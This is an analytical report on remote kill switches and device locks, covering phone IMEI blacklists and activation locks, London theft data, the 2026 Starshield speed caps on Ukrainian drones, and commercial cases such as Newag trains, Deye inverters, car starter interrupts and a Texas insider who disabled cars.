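A phone's IMEI is separate from its SIM card, which identifies the paying customer, so a thief who changes the SIM does not change the phone's identity. An operator that blocks phones usually keeps its blacklist in a database called an equipment identity register. According to *Reliability of International Mobile station Equipment Identity (IMEI)* (2020), a report from ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, the network can check the IMEI when the phone first connects, changes location or makes a call.

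The GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, runs the shared list, which it calls the Device Registry. GSMA's *Device Blocking and Data Sharing Recommended Practice* (2022) sets out how a phone's IMEI should be added to it. When a customer reports a lost or stolen phone, the operator confirms who is calling, without asking for a police report, and searches the last 30 days of call records to find the IMEI the customer was using. Within an hour, the operator should add the IMEI to its own blacklist, where it stays for at least three years. Every hour, the operator should upload its blacklist to the Device Registry and download the other operators' lists. In some countries, a national register collects the operators' lists and exchanges them with the Device Registry.

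If every operator followed these steps, a phone stolen in London would be useless on networks abroad within about three hours. In 2006 British operators promised to share their lists within 48 hours. However, the GSMA's document is not binding, and the process can fail at several points.

### Where the chain breaks

Some stolen phones are never blacklisted. In *Preventing phone theft and robbery* (2015), a study of the research then available, the criminologist Graham Farrell points out that uninsured victims have little reason to report a theft, because blocking the phone mostly benefits other people. He could find no figures on how often operators fail to blacklist a phone that a customer has reported. The British operators' 2006 agreement committed them to blocking only 80 percent of stolen phones. The industry carried out its own evaluation of the agreement and declared it a success.

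The bigger gap is in coverage. According to GSMA's *Mobile Device Theft* (2025), 130 of roughly 800 operators take part, in 42 countries. Farrell cites a 2012 count in which all the operators in eight countries, and some in another 16, were connected to the shared list. Coverage has grown since then, but a smuggler needs only one market where no operator checks the list. Some participating operators also choose to admit phones stolen in particular countries, which the GSMA criticises as "cherry-picking".

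A thief can also have a phone's IMEI altered so that the blacklist no longer blocks it. The technical standards have long required an IMEI that nobody can change after manufacture, but they do not specify how to protect it, and ITU found that some makers protected it poorly. Farrell cites a 2008 estimate that 5 to 8 percent of the phones in use in Britain had altered IMEIs, although changing one had been illegal there since 2002. Makers have improved their security since that estimate.

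Finally, the thief can export the phone or sell it for parts. Farrell describes a study in which the operator O2 gave foreign networks the British blacklist and asked them to look for calls from the phones on it. The phones turned up all over the world. The GSMA reports that stolen phones can sell at a premium in countries where the maker has no official shops.

In The National's *How London police stole a march on the rampant phone theft* (2026), police say that one gang sent up to 40,000 stolen phones to China in 2024 and 2025. Officers put this at about 40 percent of all phones stolen in London in that period. Police counts for the two years total about 153,000, which would make it at most about 26 percent, so the officers may have meant a shorter period.

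### The activation lock

Phone makers run activation locks. An erased iPhone has to contact Apple's servers before it will work again. If the owner had turned on Find My, Apple's tracking service, the servers' records link the phone to the owner's account, and the phone stays unusable until someone enters that account's password. Android phones have a similar protection. The check works like Windows activation, except that it happens again each time someone erases the phone.

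The owner can also disable a phone by marking it as lost, but the command works only if the phone is online. In late 2024 Google began adding a feature that locks an Android phone's screen when the phone loses both its mobile and Wi-Fi connections. That moves the design a little from fail-open towards fail-closed.

| | Network blacklist | Activation lock |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | The owner reports the theft and the operator adds the IMEI | The owner switches it on before any theft |
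| Enforcement point | Each operator's network | The phone and the maker's server |
| Where it works | On networks that use the list | Anywhere, whether the phone uses a mobile network or Wi-Fi |
| What has to stay secure | The IMEI | The phone's software and the owner's password |
| What a thief can still sell | A working phone abroad, or parts | Parts, or access to the owner's accounts |
| Who may lose a phone by mistake | The owner of a phone whose IMEI someone copied | A second-hand buyer whose seller never removed the lock |

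The activation lock closes the largest gap in the blacklist, because the maker's server treats a phone the same way in every country. The lock also works when the phone is on Wi-Fi, where a blacklisted phone keeps working, as GSMA's *Mobile devices* acknowledges.

The industry considered central control and rejected it. Between about 2005 and 2008 it studied a scheme called Regional Theft Guard, intended for places that did not use the blacklist. It concluded that any version would need back doors that criminals could exploit, and worried that shop staff might collude with thieves. In 2014, when politicians were calling for a kill switch, the GSMA warned that a centralised one could create an even greater security risk. Activation locks partly avoid this problem because each owner controls the lock on their own phone, but the maker still runs the server that all its locks depend on.

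The lock protects only people who use it. In the 2014/15 Crime Survey for England and Wales, a large official survey of households, about one phone owner in five had installed an app to lock the phone remotely. Apple's lock now turns on automatically when the owner turns on Find My.

### Did theft fall?

Britain has some of the best data on phone theft, because the Crime Survey asks people about stolen phones and so includes unreported thefts. Blacklists seem to have had little visible effect there. British operators agreed to share their lists in August 2006, yet about 2 percent of phone owners a year had a phone stolen in each survey from 2005/06 to 2008/09. Phones were becoming more valuable, though, so theft might have risen without the blacklists.

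The Behavioural Insights Team's *Reducing Mobile Phone Theft and Improving Security* (2016), written with the British interior ministry, reports that the share of owners with a stolen phone fell from 1.7 percent in the 2013/14 survey to 1.2 percent in the next, the largest fall in years. The survey interviewed roughly 31,000 phone owners, so a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The team thought that the makers' new security features had probably played a significant part but could not be certain. Crime in general was also falling, and there was no comparison group of phones without an activation lock.

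In London, iPhone thefts fell by 20 percent, from over 1,000 a week in 2014 to 800 a week in 2015, but the iPhone's share of all stolen phones rose slightly, from 56 percent in the team's earlier data to 58.8 percent in 2015. That share should have fallen if the lock had made iPhones much less attractive to thieves than other phones, unless a lot more Londoners had bought iPhones.

The team had no market-share figures, so it estimated roughly how common each model was from phones that happened to be inside stolen cars, which the thieves had not chosen. To measure how strongly thieves preferred a model, it divided the model's share of thefts in which the thief could choose the phone by its share of phones taken with cars. In the earlier data, four of the five most over-stolen models by this measure were iPhones. In 2015, two years after the lock arrived, an HTC phone and a Samsung took the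 top two places, but Apple was still the most over-stolen brand, so thieves evidently had not given up on iPhones.

Some legitimate dealers refused locked phones. Farrell found a Canadian firm that bought used phones by post in 2014 and would pay for Apple products only if the seller had switched off Find My. A thief with a locked iPhone could still find a less careful buyer.

The GSMA's own figure is less encouraging for both locks. Operators that use the Device Registry report about 1 percent of active subscribers' phones stolen each year, a rate that has stayed steady. The GSMA says anti-theft measures worked but more sophisticated criminals cancelled out the gain. The figure is a poor measure of theft, however, because the GSMA tells operators to treat lost and stolen phones alike. If people lose phones at a constant rate, the figure would partly hide a real fall in theft.

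Colombia is often cited as a success for network controls, but the fall in duplicated IMEIs there does not show that thieves stole fewer phones. In 2016, almost 13 percent of IMEIs in Colombia were linked to three or more phone numbers within 30 days, which suggested that several phones were sharing them. Colombia began to act against duplicates in 2017, and ITU's chart shows a sharp fall by mid-2018. *Using IMEI control systems to combat stolen, fraudulent, and counterfeit mobile phones*, Gumbiner's case study for the market research firm IDC, also describes the system as successful. But a regulator that blocks duplicated IMEIs will find fewer of them, and some of the duplicates probably came from cheap counterfeits that nobody had stolen, or from people who often swap SIM cards.

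Cars are the best precedent for a lock that reduced theft. Farrell reports that better vehicle security, including electronic immobilisers, has often cut car theft by around three quarters in advanced countries. Governments had to push car makers to improve security. But cars are harder than phones to ship abroad unnoticed, and joyriders had no use for a car that would not start.

### London's phone thefts since the locks

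Telecompaper's *Mobile UK welcomes mobile phone theft crackdown in London* gives recent police counts of phone thefts, including robberies. These counts show how well the 2015 improvement lasted.

| Period | Phones stolen in London | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | About 70,000 | Behavioural Insights Team |
| 2022 report by the police | More than 90,000 | GSMA |
| 2024 | 81,439 | Telecompaper |
| 2025 | 71,867 | Telecompaper |
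| January to August 2026 | 39,793 (49,136 in the same months of 2025) | Telecompaper |

The rows may not use exactly the same definitions. Mata's *What to do if you are the victim of a phone theft* gives 117,211 for 2024, perhaps from a wider count, but does not explain why its figure differs from the table's. Thieves stole about as many phones in London in 2025 as in 2015, although activation locks were close to universal by 2025. The locks may have kept the number from going higher, since phones had become much more valuable to steal, but they did not produce a lasting fall.

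Street robbery also grew elsewhere. New York's mayor announced a rise in phone robberies in February 2024. In England and Wales, an estimated 78,000 people had a phone or bag snatched in the street in one year, an increase of 153 percent, according to Neighbourhood Watch's *mobile phone theft*. A phone snatched while in use is usually unlocked, so it may give the thief access to bank accounts and messages. In *GSMA White Paper*, a presentation by a Google manager and a GSMA director, Stanetsky and Smith (2024) concluded that thieves now care more about the data than the handset. Neither blacklists nor activation locks were designed to stop a thief from using the data on an unlocked phone.

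The gang that exported to China paid street thieves $400 for each phone. Some then sold for up to $5,000, according to The National, which is more than most new phones cost and may be exceptional. The $400 matters more because it could help show whether anyone was getting locked phones to work. If most of the phones were locked and no one could unlock them, the gang was paying for parts. If the parts are worth less than $400, someone further along the chain was getting the phones to work. Comparing the price of a locked iPhone with the price of the same model's parts would help show which was happening.

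The fall in thefts since 2025 probably has little to do with the locks, which had been in place for years. *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (Metropolitan Police, 2026) reports more than 700 arrests in a month, and *London phone theft crackdown leads to 700 arrests* (Tahir, 2026) describes officers chasing thieves on adapted motorbikes. Thefts fell most in the West End, where the police had set up a new command centre. Other crimes fell too, and *'London is safe'* (Knight) reports a 14 percent drop in all neighbourhood crime in the year to June 2026.

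In one change that did involve a phone maker, the police and Apple began to share information about what happens to stolen phones. The police call this a significant reason for an 18 percent fall in iPhone thefts in a year, according to The News International's *Apple teams up with London police to crack down on iPhone theft* (2026). Yet thefts of all phones fell by 19 percent between the first eight months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. They fell by 22 percent on The National's counts for the year to August, though the newspaper itself gives 29 percent. The periods do not match exactly, but iPhone thefts do not appear to have fallen more than thefts of other phones. More police on the streets would explain both falls.

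### When a copied number blocks a genuine phone

An altered phone often carries an IMEI copied from another phone. Suppose a stolen phone carries the IMEI of one that Ana bought honestly. If the man now using the stolen phone loses it and reports the loss, his operator finds the IMEI in his call records and blacklists it, and Ana's phone stops working.

The GSMA's recommended practice is meant to prevent this. Operators should look for duplicates on their own network before blocking a number and should not block one they know somebody has copied. If Ana uses a different operator, though, the search may not find her. She would then have trouble getting the entry removed, because only the operator that made it can do so, and other operators can ask for a review only in exceptional cases. The GSMA's default advice to a customer in her position is to go back to the shop that sold the phone, which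 makes sense for someone who bought a stolen phone but doesn't help Ana. Operators are also supposed to accept loss reports in good faith, so a false report could get someone's phone blocked as well.

If networks don't blacklist duplicated numbers, Ana's phone keeps working, but so does the stolen phone that shares her number. Farrell wants networks to blacklist duplicates, as Vodafone did in Ireland, and thinks they could easily identify the few phones with a legitimate reason to share a number. The ITU warns that doing so could bring complaints and lawsuits from genuine owners. The choice depends on whether an operator can easily tell the original from the copy. It can sometimes do so by recording which SIM card belongs with an IMEI, so that Ana's card overrides the block on her number.

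ITU also describes a more thorough solution, which nobody had implemented as of 2020. The maker would install a secret key in each phone at the factory. The network would send the phone a random number to sign and check the signature against a certificate that ties the key to the IMEI. A copy would have Ana's IMEI but not her phone's key, so it would fail the check. A signature-gated chip uses the same mathematics, but the authority signs and the chip checks.

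Pakistan's regulator blocked around 53 million IMEIs in 2019, of which it considered 15 million false. In 2026 Peru's regulator blocked roughly 300,000 phones in three rounds, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *OSIPTEL Begins Third Mass Blocking of 100,000 Unregistered Phones in Peru*. It blocked phones with copied IMEIs and phones missing from the country's whitelist, and users had up to two business days after a text message to register in person.

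These totals do not show how many genuine owners lost service. If one in a hundred phones in Peru's campaign had been a genuine phone whose identification number had been copied, about 3,000 people would have had to prove they owned their phones. To measure the rate, a regulator would need to publish how many blocks it reversed, how long each owner waited, and an estimate of how many people bought another phone instead.

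### Do blocked phones stay unused?

Theft counts also depend on policing, the value of phones and the number of people carrying them, so they are an indirect measure of how well a lock works. The share of blocked phones that somebody later uses is a more direct measure, and London may soon have it. The city's mayor, Sadiq Khan, says in *Phone thieves are losing their grip on London* that Apple has agreed to share data on when, where and how stolen phones reconnect. He also says that four out of five phones stolen in the city are iPhones, so Apple's data would cover most of the city's stolen phones.

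Apple could follow every iPhone reported stolen in London in a given month and publish the share that came back into use within a year, by country and by whether the activation lock was on. A street thief usually cannot tell whether a phone has the lock on before taking it, so the comparison would be close to an experiment on what the lock does after a theft. If 30 percent of phones without the lock on came back into use but only 3 percent of those with it on, the lock would be stopping about nine tenths of the reuse. The comparison could not show how many thieves the lock deters.

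Operators could repeat O2's study by sending a sample of blacklisted numbers to networks in countries that do not use the list. The result would be a minimum, because it would miss phones with altered numbers. Phones sold for parts would appear in neither set of data, because they never reconnect as whole phones. The police could estimate the share sold for parts by recording how many of the thousands of handsets they have seized from exporters were still locked and how many had already been opened or taken apart.

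## When the controller of the switch uses it against customers

Most of the locks described so far acted against pirates, thieves or enemy soldiers. Opponents of kill switches worry more that the controller will use the switch against customers, and in October 2026 that seems to have happened to the Ukrainian army. Early that year SpaceX and Ukraine had agreed on a speed limit and a whitelist to keep Russian troops off Starlink, though one Russian agent got more than 1,000 terminals onto the list (Khimich, *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis*, 2026). Eight months later, somebody applied a speed limit to Ukraine's own military terminals.

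### The October limits

Starshield is SpaceX's version of Starlink for governments. It uses the same satellites, and the Pentagon is its biggest customer, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*. Ukrainian drone pilots need Starshield because ordinary terminals in Ukraine have lost their connection at about 70 to 90 kilometres an hour since early 2026. Special military accounts are exempt. Kirill Lyukov, who runs the drone department of a charity that equips the army, describes the speed limit and the exemption in Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026).

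During the night of 13 to 14 October, drones on the exempt accounts began losing their connections in flight, with no warning to Ukraine. Its forces called SpaceX's customer support, which told them Starshield would now be restricted on anything moving at 100 miles an hour (161 kilometres an hour) or more, according to a Fox News source cited in Financial Express' *Elon Musk defends Starlink restrictions in Ukraine*. The cap applied to how fast a terminal could move, not to its data speed, though many reports call it a slowdown.

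Units in the field measured inconsistent speed limits. Interfax-Ukraine gives thresholds from 72 to 161 kilometres an hour, depending on the equipment. Meduza reports a limit of 160 on the first day, 60 to 80 on the second and a higher one on the third, whereas Militarnyi reports mixed thresholds first and 160 from 15 October. On 19 October President Volodymyr Zelensky said that equipment stopped at speeds between 130 and 161, depending on the part of the front, according to UA.News' *Himes may not support SpaceX funding over Starshield disruptions* (2026). The lowest figures are close to the limit on ordinary terminals, so some accounts may have lost their exemption altogether for a time.

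The speed cap barely affected soldiers with stationary terminals or pilots of short-range drones steered by radio. It mainly hurt two kinds of fast drone. Interceptors need a connection at 450 kilometres an hour or more to chase Russia's jet-powered Shahed attack drones, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026). Mid-range strike drones, which attack Russian supply lines 50 to 200 kilometres away, normally fly at about twice the cap. Stefan Korshak of the Kyiv Post, whom TechRadar cites, credits them with cutting road deliveries of fuel by 60 percent over the summer, and says the cap ended that campaign "effectively at the flip of a switch". Pilots later told reporters that the effect was more gradual, because they could still fly slowly.

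The cap came during a dispute between Washington and Kyiv over Ukrainian strikes on Russian refineries. President Trump blamed the strikes for high fuel prices before the November elections, and on 9 October his envoys told Ukrainian officials in Miami that Washington was frustrated that the strikes had not stopped. Lyukov points out that the cap made little sense as a way to protect refineries, because Starlink and Starshield do not work over Russia and Ukraine steers those strikes by other means. The cap could only have worked as pressure, though Lyukov did not rule out a software fault.

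The slowdown is hard to explain as a fault, given that a support desk could name the limit and given how the episode ended. Officials cited by the Wall Street Journal said that Trump telephoned Musk on 21 October and asked him to lift the cap, and that the system worked more normally the next day (Mint, *Trump called Elon Musk, expressed frustration over Starlink slowdown in Ukraine*). Ukraine announced the restoration on 24 October, ten days after the limits began. Its defence minister, Yevhenii Khmara, said that drones now had a stable connection above 400 kilometres an hour.

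Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the cutoff had caused Ukrainian deaths. He may be right, but nobody has published an estimate. Any estimate should leave out the at least nine people killed by ballistic missiles in Kyiv that month, because the drones that lost their connection did not defend against such missiles, and Ukrainian officials blamed those deaths on missing American intelligence.

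### Who gave the order

The public still does not know who ordered the cap. Reuters' sources, two US officials and a Western official, said that the order came from inside the White House and that Pentagon leaders had received a message that the service needed to be slowed, but they did not say who had made the decision. A week after the cap began, the Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had ordered it, which Reuters could not immediately verify, according to Geo News' *Musk's Starlink slowdown hampered Ukraine's drone operations, WSJ reports* (2026). One of the Journal's sources said that Musk and Trump had spoken before the cap. The Journal also reported that SpaceX and the White House had tried to agree on a statement that they had coordinated their actions, according to UNN's *Musk himself ordered Starshield's operations for Ukraine to be restricted* (2026).

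The people quoted in CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* also blame Musk. They said he had spoken to officials several times beforehand to learn what the president thought. More accounts followed in the next few weeks. KJZZ's *Musk says SpaceX did restrict Starlink* (2026) reports Musk's partial admission of 24 October, and Hindustan Times' *Top Democrat lawmaker threatens to block SpaceX's federal funding* (2026) relays what CNN's sources said in November.

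| Who | Account of the October cap |
|---|---|
| Reuters' three officials | The order came from inside the White House |
| A senior US official, to Reuters | The president never made such a request |
| Musk, mid-October | The US military, and ultimately the president, decides any limit on Starshield |
| Trump, 19 October | He did not know who it was and wanted to find out |
| Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, 20 October | The Pentagon changed nothing, and Starlink can act under its terms of service |
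| Sources of the Wall Street Journal and CBS News | Musk decided, after talking to the administration |
| Musk, 24 October | Ukraine broke Starlink's terms and that "loophole" is now closed; Starshield is the government's affair |
| A CNN source, November | SpaceX executives and defence officials privately told lawmakers that the White House ordered it |
| Other US officials, to CNN | Musk acted on his own |

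Many of these accounts would fit together if Musk had asked Trump what he thought, taken the answer as permission and given the order himself. Trump could then deny giving an order, and Musk could say he had done what the president wanted. The Telegraph's sources said Musk had brought the idea to Trump, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Pentagon watchdog rejects bipartisan plea to investigate Starlink disruption, AP reports*. But this version relies on unnamed people, many of whom had a reason to shift the blame, and it does not explain the message that Reuters' sources say the Pentagon received.

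Musk's complaint about the terms of service does not explain the cap on Starshield either. According to The Vanguard USA's *Musk says SpaceX throttled Starlink as Ukraine speeds return* (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, now an adviser to Zelensky, replied that ordinary Starlink terminals in Ukraine cut out at 70 to 90 kilometres an hour and do not work in Russia. He said the army therefore "physically cannot" use them for medium- or long-range strikes. Musk may have meant that the loophole was the exempt accounts, which run over SpaceX's commercial satellites. If so, he was admitting to the Starshield cap but calling it a change to Starlink.

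A published contract might show which of them had the right to decide, but the terms of Ukraine's access are largely classified, and even the basic facts are disputed. Militarnyi relays a claim that the contract runs to April 2027 and that Germany pays for it, while the Fox source gives an end date of 15 May 2027. According to Voice of America's *Рубіо*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on 2 December that the Starshield contracts were not final and not yet in force, though Ukraine had by then been using the service for about two years.

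### Requests for an answer

Nine senators, four Republicans and five Democrats, asked the Pentagon's inspector general on 15 October to investigate whether US officials had directed, approved or known in advance of the changes. He replied on 27 October that their concerns were a matter for the Air Force. The department's own officials might have been involved. Newsday's *Pentagon watchdog tells lawmakers it won't investigate Starlink slowdowns to Ukraine* (2026) reports that, according to his spokeswoman, the office might reconsider if new information came to light.

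Members of Congress kept asking for an explanation of the restrictions. DeLauro and McCollum (2026), two senior Democrats on the House committee that funds the government, wrote to Hegseth on 19 October, giving him 30 days to report who had authorised the restrictions, under what authority, why, for how long and with what effect. Two senators told SpaceX to preserve its records and explain itself by 30 November, according to Outlook India's *Starshield Row Returns*. Himes (2026), the Democrat due to chair the House Intelligence Committee from January, wrote to Musk that SpaceX had given his staff no substantive response to several requests for a briefing. He also argued that running Starshield over commercial satellites did not authorise the company to change the service unilaterally.

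Himes has some leverage because Congress can withhold money for a project until the company meets set conditions, as Mollman explains in *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute* (2026). In a classified message to the director of national intelligence, he refused to fund "government systems that the government will not fully control". Congress had not withheld the money by 21 November, however, and he may lack the votes. NATO made its own enquiries, but on 1 December a senior official of the alliance said that it had yet to determine who was restricting the service, according to NV's *NATO confused about what is going on with Starshield in Ukraine* (2026).

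### The November limits

By then Ukrainian units had also met a second set of limits, a renewed speed cap of 100 miles an hour that began on 10 November, according to Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report. A Ukrainian official told Axios that the cap came in over three days and disrupted 10 percent of missions on the first, half on the second and all of them on the third, as Delo.ua's *Ситуация с Starshield в Украине остается нерешенной* relays. SpaceX told Ukraine that the cap was a technical issue and told Axios "This is false. There has been no change", according to The Kyiv Independent's *Zelensky says Starshield restrictions give Russia more room to attack*.

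In late November, normal service returned over Ukrainian-held territory, but the cap remained over the occupied areas. A senior member of the military called this a political decision in The Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*. A software fault is very unlikely to follow the front line. Zelensky objected that such a line partly treats occupied land as no longer Ukrainian. He also objected on military grounds, because Ukraine prefers to shoot down Russian drones before they reach its cities.

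Pilots told the Journal that the limit varied. Some reached 125 miles an hour over occupied land, while others lost the link at low speed. One said that pilots now needed more drones for each target. A partial limit like this is easier to deny than a complete shutdown, because any single lost drone could have another cause.

Ukraine could not easily change supplier. European satellite networks are much smaller and their terminals cost more, while the Israeli service HiSKY needs specialists present during a mission. Many Ukrainian drones are built around SpaceX's equipment, and fitting another system often means sending them back to the factory. Much of the switch's power comes from this dependence.

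### Musk's decisions in 2022

Musk had made two decisions about Ukrainian coverage in the first year of the war, and people often confuse them. In September 2022 Ukraine wanted to use Starlink to guide naval drones against the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk at first said that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off coverage near the coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to switch it on because doing so would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction. Such a refusal can decide a battle, but it is not remote disabling, because Ukraine lost no service it had been using.

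The other decision cut off a working service. *Elon Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Sept 2022*, a Reuters report republished by Mint, cites three people who said Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was then trying to retake. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection and artillery units struggled to aim. A Ukrainian officer said that this caused troops to fail in their attempt to encircle a Russian position at Beryslav, although Ukraine later took the town. The three sources believed that Musk feared Russian nuclear retaliation. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not identify an error, and Musk had written a few months before the report that "we would never do such a thing".

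Nobody has established when the order came (one source said 30 September) or how long the outage lasted. Ukraine was then getting Starlink through a mixture of donations and subscriptions, without a Pentagon contract. A congressional aide told the Associated Press that concern about Musk's control was part of the reason for creating Starshield. Four years later, the government and SpaceX each say that the other controls the switch, although Starshield should have given the government control.

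### Trains, inverters, cars and a racing game

The commercial cases involve smaller stakes and better evidence. In 2022 an independent Polish workshop, SPS, overhauled several trains for the regional railway Koleje Dolnośląskie, but the trains would not start afterwards. SPS hired three security researchers from the group Dragon Sector, who got them running again. In December 2023 the researchers announced that the trains' control software contained conditions for stopping them. For example, a train could lock after standing still for days, or if its position matched a workshop that competed with the maker, Newag. They reported finding such code in most of the roughly 30 trains they examined. Newag denied installing any lock, suggested that others had tampered with the software, and sued both the researchers and SPS.

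If the researchers are right, this was a relocation lock like those on machine tools, but the buyer did not know about it. The railway owned the trains, and nobody has pointed to a term of sale that allowed the maker to disable them for being at a rival's workshop. The lock was found only because SPS paid outsiders to look for it.

Deye, a Chinese manufacturer, makes inverters, which turn the current from solar panels into household power. In November 2024 some of its inverters in the United States, Britain and Pakistan stopped working and displayed a message that they were not allowed in that country. In the United States, Sol-Ark sells Deye-built inverters under its own name, and the disabled ones were Deye-branded units that had arrived by other routes. Sol-Ark said it had no control over inverters without its brand. Deye said that its agreements barred sales in those markets and that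 an automatic check, not a person, had triggered the shutdown. But somebody at Deye must have written the rule that the check applied. The agreements were with distributors, so a household that had bought a working inverter had never accepted them.

Many American car lenders who serve people with poor credit fit a device that can stop the car from starting. These lenders have the clearest permission of all, because borrowers agree to the device in writing. The New York Times reported in 2014 that about two million cars had one. Lenders say the devices let them lend to people they would otherwise refuse. Borrowers told the newspaper they had been stranded, and one mother could not drive her sick daughter to hospital because she was a few days late with a payment.

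The dispute is mostly about lenders who go beyond what the borrower signed. In August 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued USASF Servicing, which collected loans for a chain of used-car dealers. The bureau alleged that the company wrongly disabled cars at least 7,500 times and sounded more than 71,000 mistaken late-payment warnings, including when borrowers were not in default. Some of these may have resulted from errors in the payment records, which would make them accidents rather than misuse. The borrower cannot start a disabled car in either case, and only the lender can see the records.

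The racing game The Crew needed Ubisoft's servers even when someone played alone. Ubisoft stopped selling it in December 2023, closed the servers at the end of March 2024, and then removed it from owners' accounts. The company cited the cost of infrastructure and expiring licences, and refunded recent buyers. Two Californian players sued, saying they had believed they were buying the game. Ubisoft argued that customers had bought only a licence and that it had warned them on the packaging that it could end online access with 30 days' notice.

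Fans built replacement servers and had the game running again in September 2025, about 17 months after the shutdown. By then the shutdown had helped a European petition against the practice gather more than a million signatures. Sony caused much less dispute when it withdrew its shooting game Concord in September 2024, two weeks after release, and refunded everyone.

| Case | Who decided | What the terms allowed | Who could check | Time until reversal |
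|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starshield, October 2026 | Disputed: Musk, the White House or both | Largely classified | The inspector general, who declined, and Congress | 10 days |
| Starlink around Kherson, 2022 | Musk, according to Reuters' sources | Unknown | Nobody outside SpaceX | Unknown |
| Newag trains | Newag, according to the researchers; Newag denies it | No known permission | The owner, by hiring specialists | Months, by outsiders |
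| Deye inverters | Deye, through an automatic rule | Limits on where distributors could sell | Nobody outside Deye | No general reversal known |
| Starter locks | The lender | Disabling after a missed payment | Regulators, by demanding records | Usually when the lender relents |
| The Crew | Ubisoft | Ending online access after notice, according to Ubisoft | Courts, afterwards | Never by Ubisoft; 17 months by fans |

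### Would several signers have prevented it?

Having several signers can prevent misuse only if it takes more than one of them to stop the chips. Under Buterin's three-out-of-three rule, any one body can stop them by refusing to sign, while under the two-out-of-three rule that Petrie suggests, two would have to refuse.

Nobody will disclose who ordered the October 2026 cap, so it is unclear whether a rule requiring both SpaceX and the US government to approve any restriction would have prevented it. The rule would have stopped Musk if he acted alone, but not if the White House gave the order and SpaceX obeyed, since both would then have approved. Only a party on the customer's side, such as Ukraine itself or Germany as the reported payer, could have blocked the cap in either case. Even in 2022 the government might not have been much of a check, since Reuters reported that some senior US officials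 shared Musk's fear of escalation.

Requiring a second signature from the Polish railway itself would have protected it, but a signature rule cannot govern a lock that the buyer does not know exists. An independent signer who checked each borrower's payments could have prevented many of the wrongful car shutdowns, though with thousands of orders a year, that signer might well start approving them unread. Extra signers would have achieved little for The Crew, because Ubisoft stopped running the game's servers, and a signature rule cannot make a company keep its servers on.

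Signers also have to be independent in practice. SpaceX depends on federal contracts worth billions of dollars, and the Pentagon depends on SpaceX's satellites, so each has reasons not to obstruct the other. Suppose again that each of three bodies has a 3 percent chance of misusing its signature in any year. If they decide independently, requiring two refusals instead of one to cause a stoppage cuts the chance of one within ten years from about 60 percent to about 2.6 percent. But if a body that misuses its signature has a 30 percent chance of getting another to do the same, the chance rises to about 23 percent.

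Signatures that name no device, as Buterin proposes, would have helped more than extra signers, because the controller could not have singled out particular customers. Whoever capped Ukraine's terminals would have had to cap the Pentagon's as well. Deye could not have stopped American inverters and left the others running, and a lender would have had to immobilise every borrower's car. Such signatures would not have helped players of The Crew, because Ubisoft shut the game down for everybody at once.

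### How common is it?

The public usually learns of cases like these when the victim is an army or can afford specialists, so the known cases are probably a small part of the total. Six former senior US officials told Reuters that both the Biden and Trump administrations had asked SpaceX to adjust Starlink's availability in various countries, according to The New Republic's *Elon Musk Straight Up Admits He Shut Off Starlink to Ukraine*. Nobody has published a list of those requests, and some may have been justified.

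SpaceX cut off Ukrainian forces in two separate disputes in about 4.8 years of service, if the Reuters account of 2022 is right and the October and November limits count as one. With so few events, the rate could be anywhere from one dispute in 20 years to three in two years. Even the lower end, 5 percent a year, is above the 3 percent assumed for Buterin's signers. But a controller has the most reason to interfere during a war, and the case is famous because of the interference, so these rates are weak evidence of the risk to ordinary customers.

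For October, the five items that DeLauro and McCollum requested would be enough if SpaceX's own log of the change came with them. The log should show when the limit was changed, which employee changed it and who had asked for the change. SpaceX is now publicly traded, and a group of senators has reminded Musk that the company has legal duties to inform its shareholders.

To help measure how often controllers use the switch against customers, SpaceX could publish a yearly count of the restrictions it imposes on paying customers, listing for each the requester, the contract term it relied on, the number of terminals and the duration. Some technology companies already publish counts of government requests for data. Inverter and train makers could disclose every condition under which their software stops the equipment, and an independent laboratory could compare that list with the code.

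Car lenders could calculate a rate of wrongful shutdowns soonest, because they already have both the number of wrongful shutdowns and the total. The consumer bureau could count 7,500 wrongful shutdowns by USASF because it had the power to demand records, but that count is hard to interpret without the total. It would be 1.5 percent of shutdowns if USASF disabled cars 500,000 times in that period, and half if it did so 15,000 times.

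## When an insider or attacker gets hold of the switch

The carmakers, lenders and officials who disable equipment for a bad reason usually have the right to operate the switch. In other cases, someone without that right got hold of it. The best-known example involves the kind of starter lock that American car lenders use against late payers.

### A borrowed password in Texas

Texas Auto Center, a group of four car dealerships around Austin, fitted cars it sold on credit with a small device that could sound the horn or stop the engine from starting. Staff controlled the devices through a website run by Pay Technologies, a Cleveland company.

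In February 2010, more than 100 customers of a car dealership found that their cars would not start or that their horns kept sounding. Carlton (2010, *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet*) reported that police had arrested a 20-year-old man whom the dealership had dismissed, and charged him with felony breach of computer security. He had been a collection agent, according to ITBusiness.ca. The dealership had closed his account when he left, but he allegedly logged in with a former colleague's password, according to Cluley's *Remote hacker immobilises over 100 cars*. The press seems not to have covered the outcome in court, so this is the police's and the dealer's version.

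That one password gave him access to the whole system. He began with particular customers, then found he could reach every car with the device and worked his way down the list. Infosecurity Magazine's *Disgruntled employee accused of remotely disabling over 100 cars* mentions 1,100 customers, while TXGarage's *Disgruntled Employee Hacked Austin Car Buyers* gives 2,300 cars. On those figures, he disabled between 4 and 9 percent of the cars he could reach.

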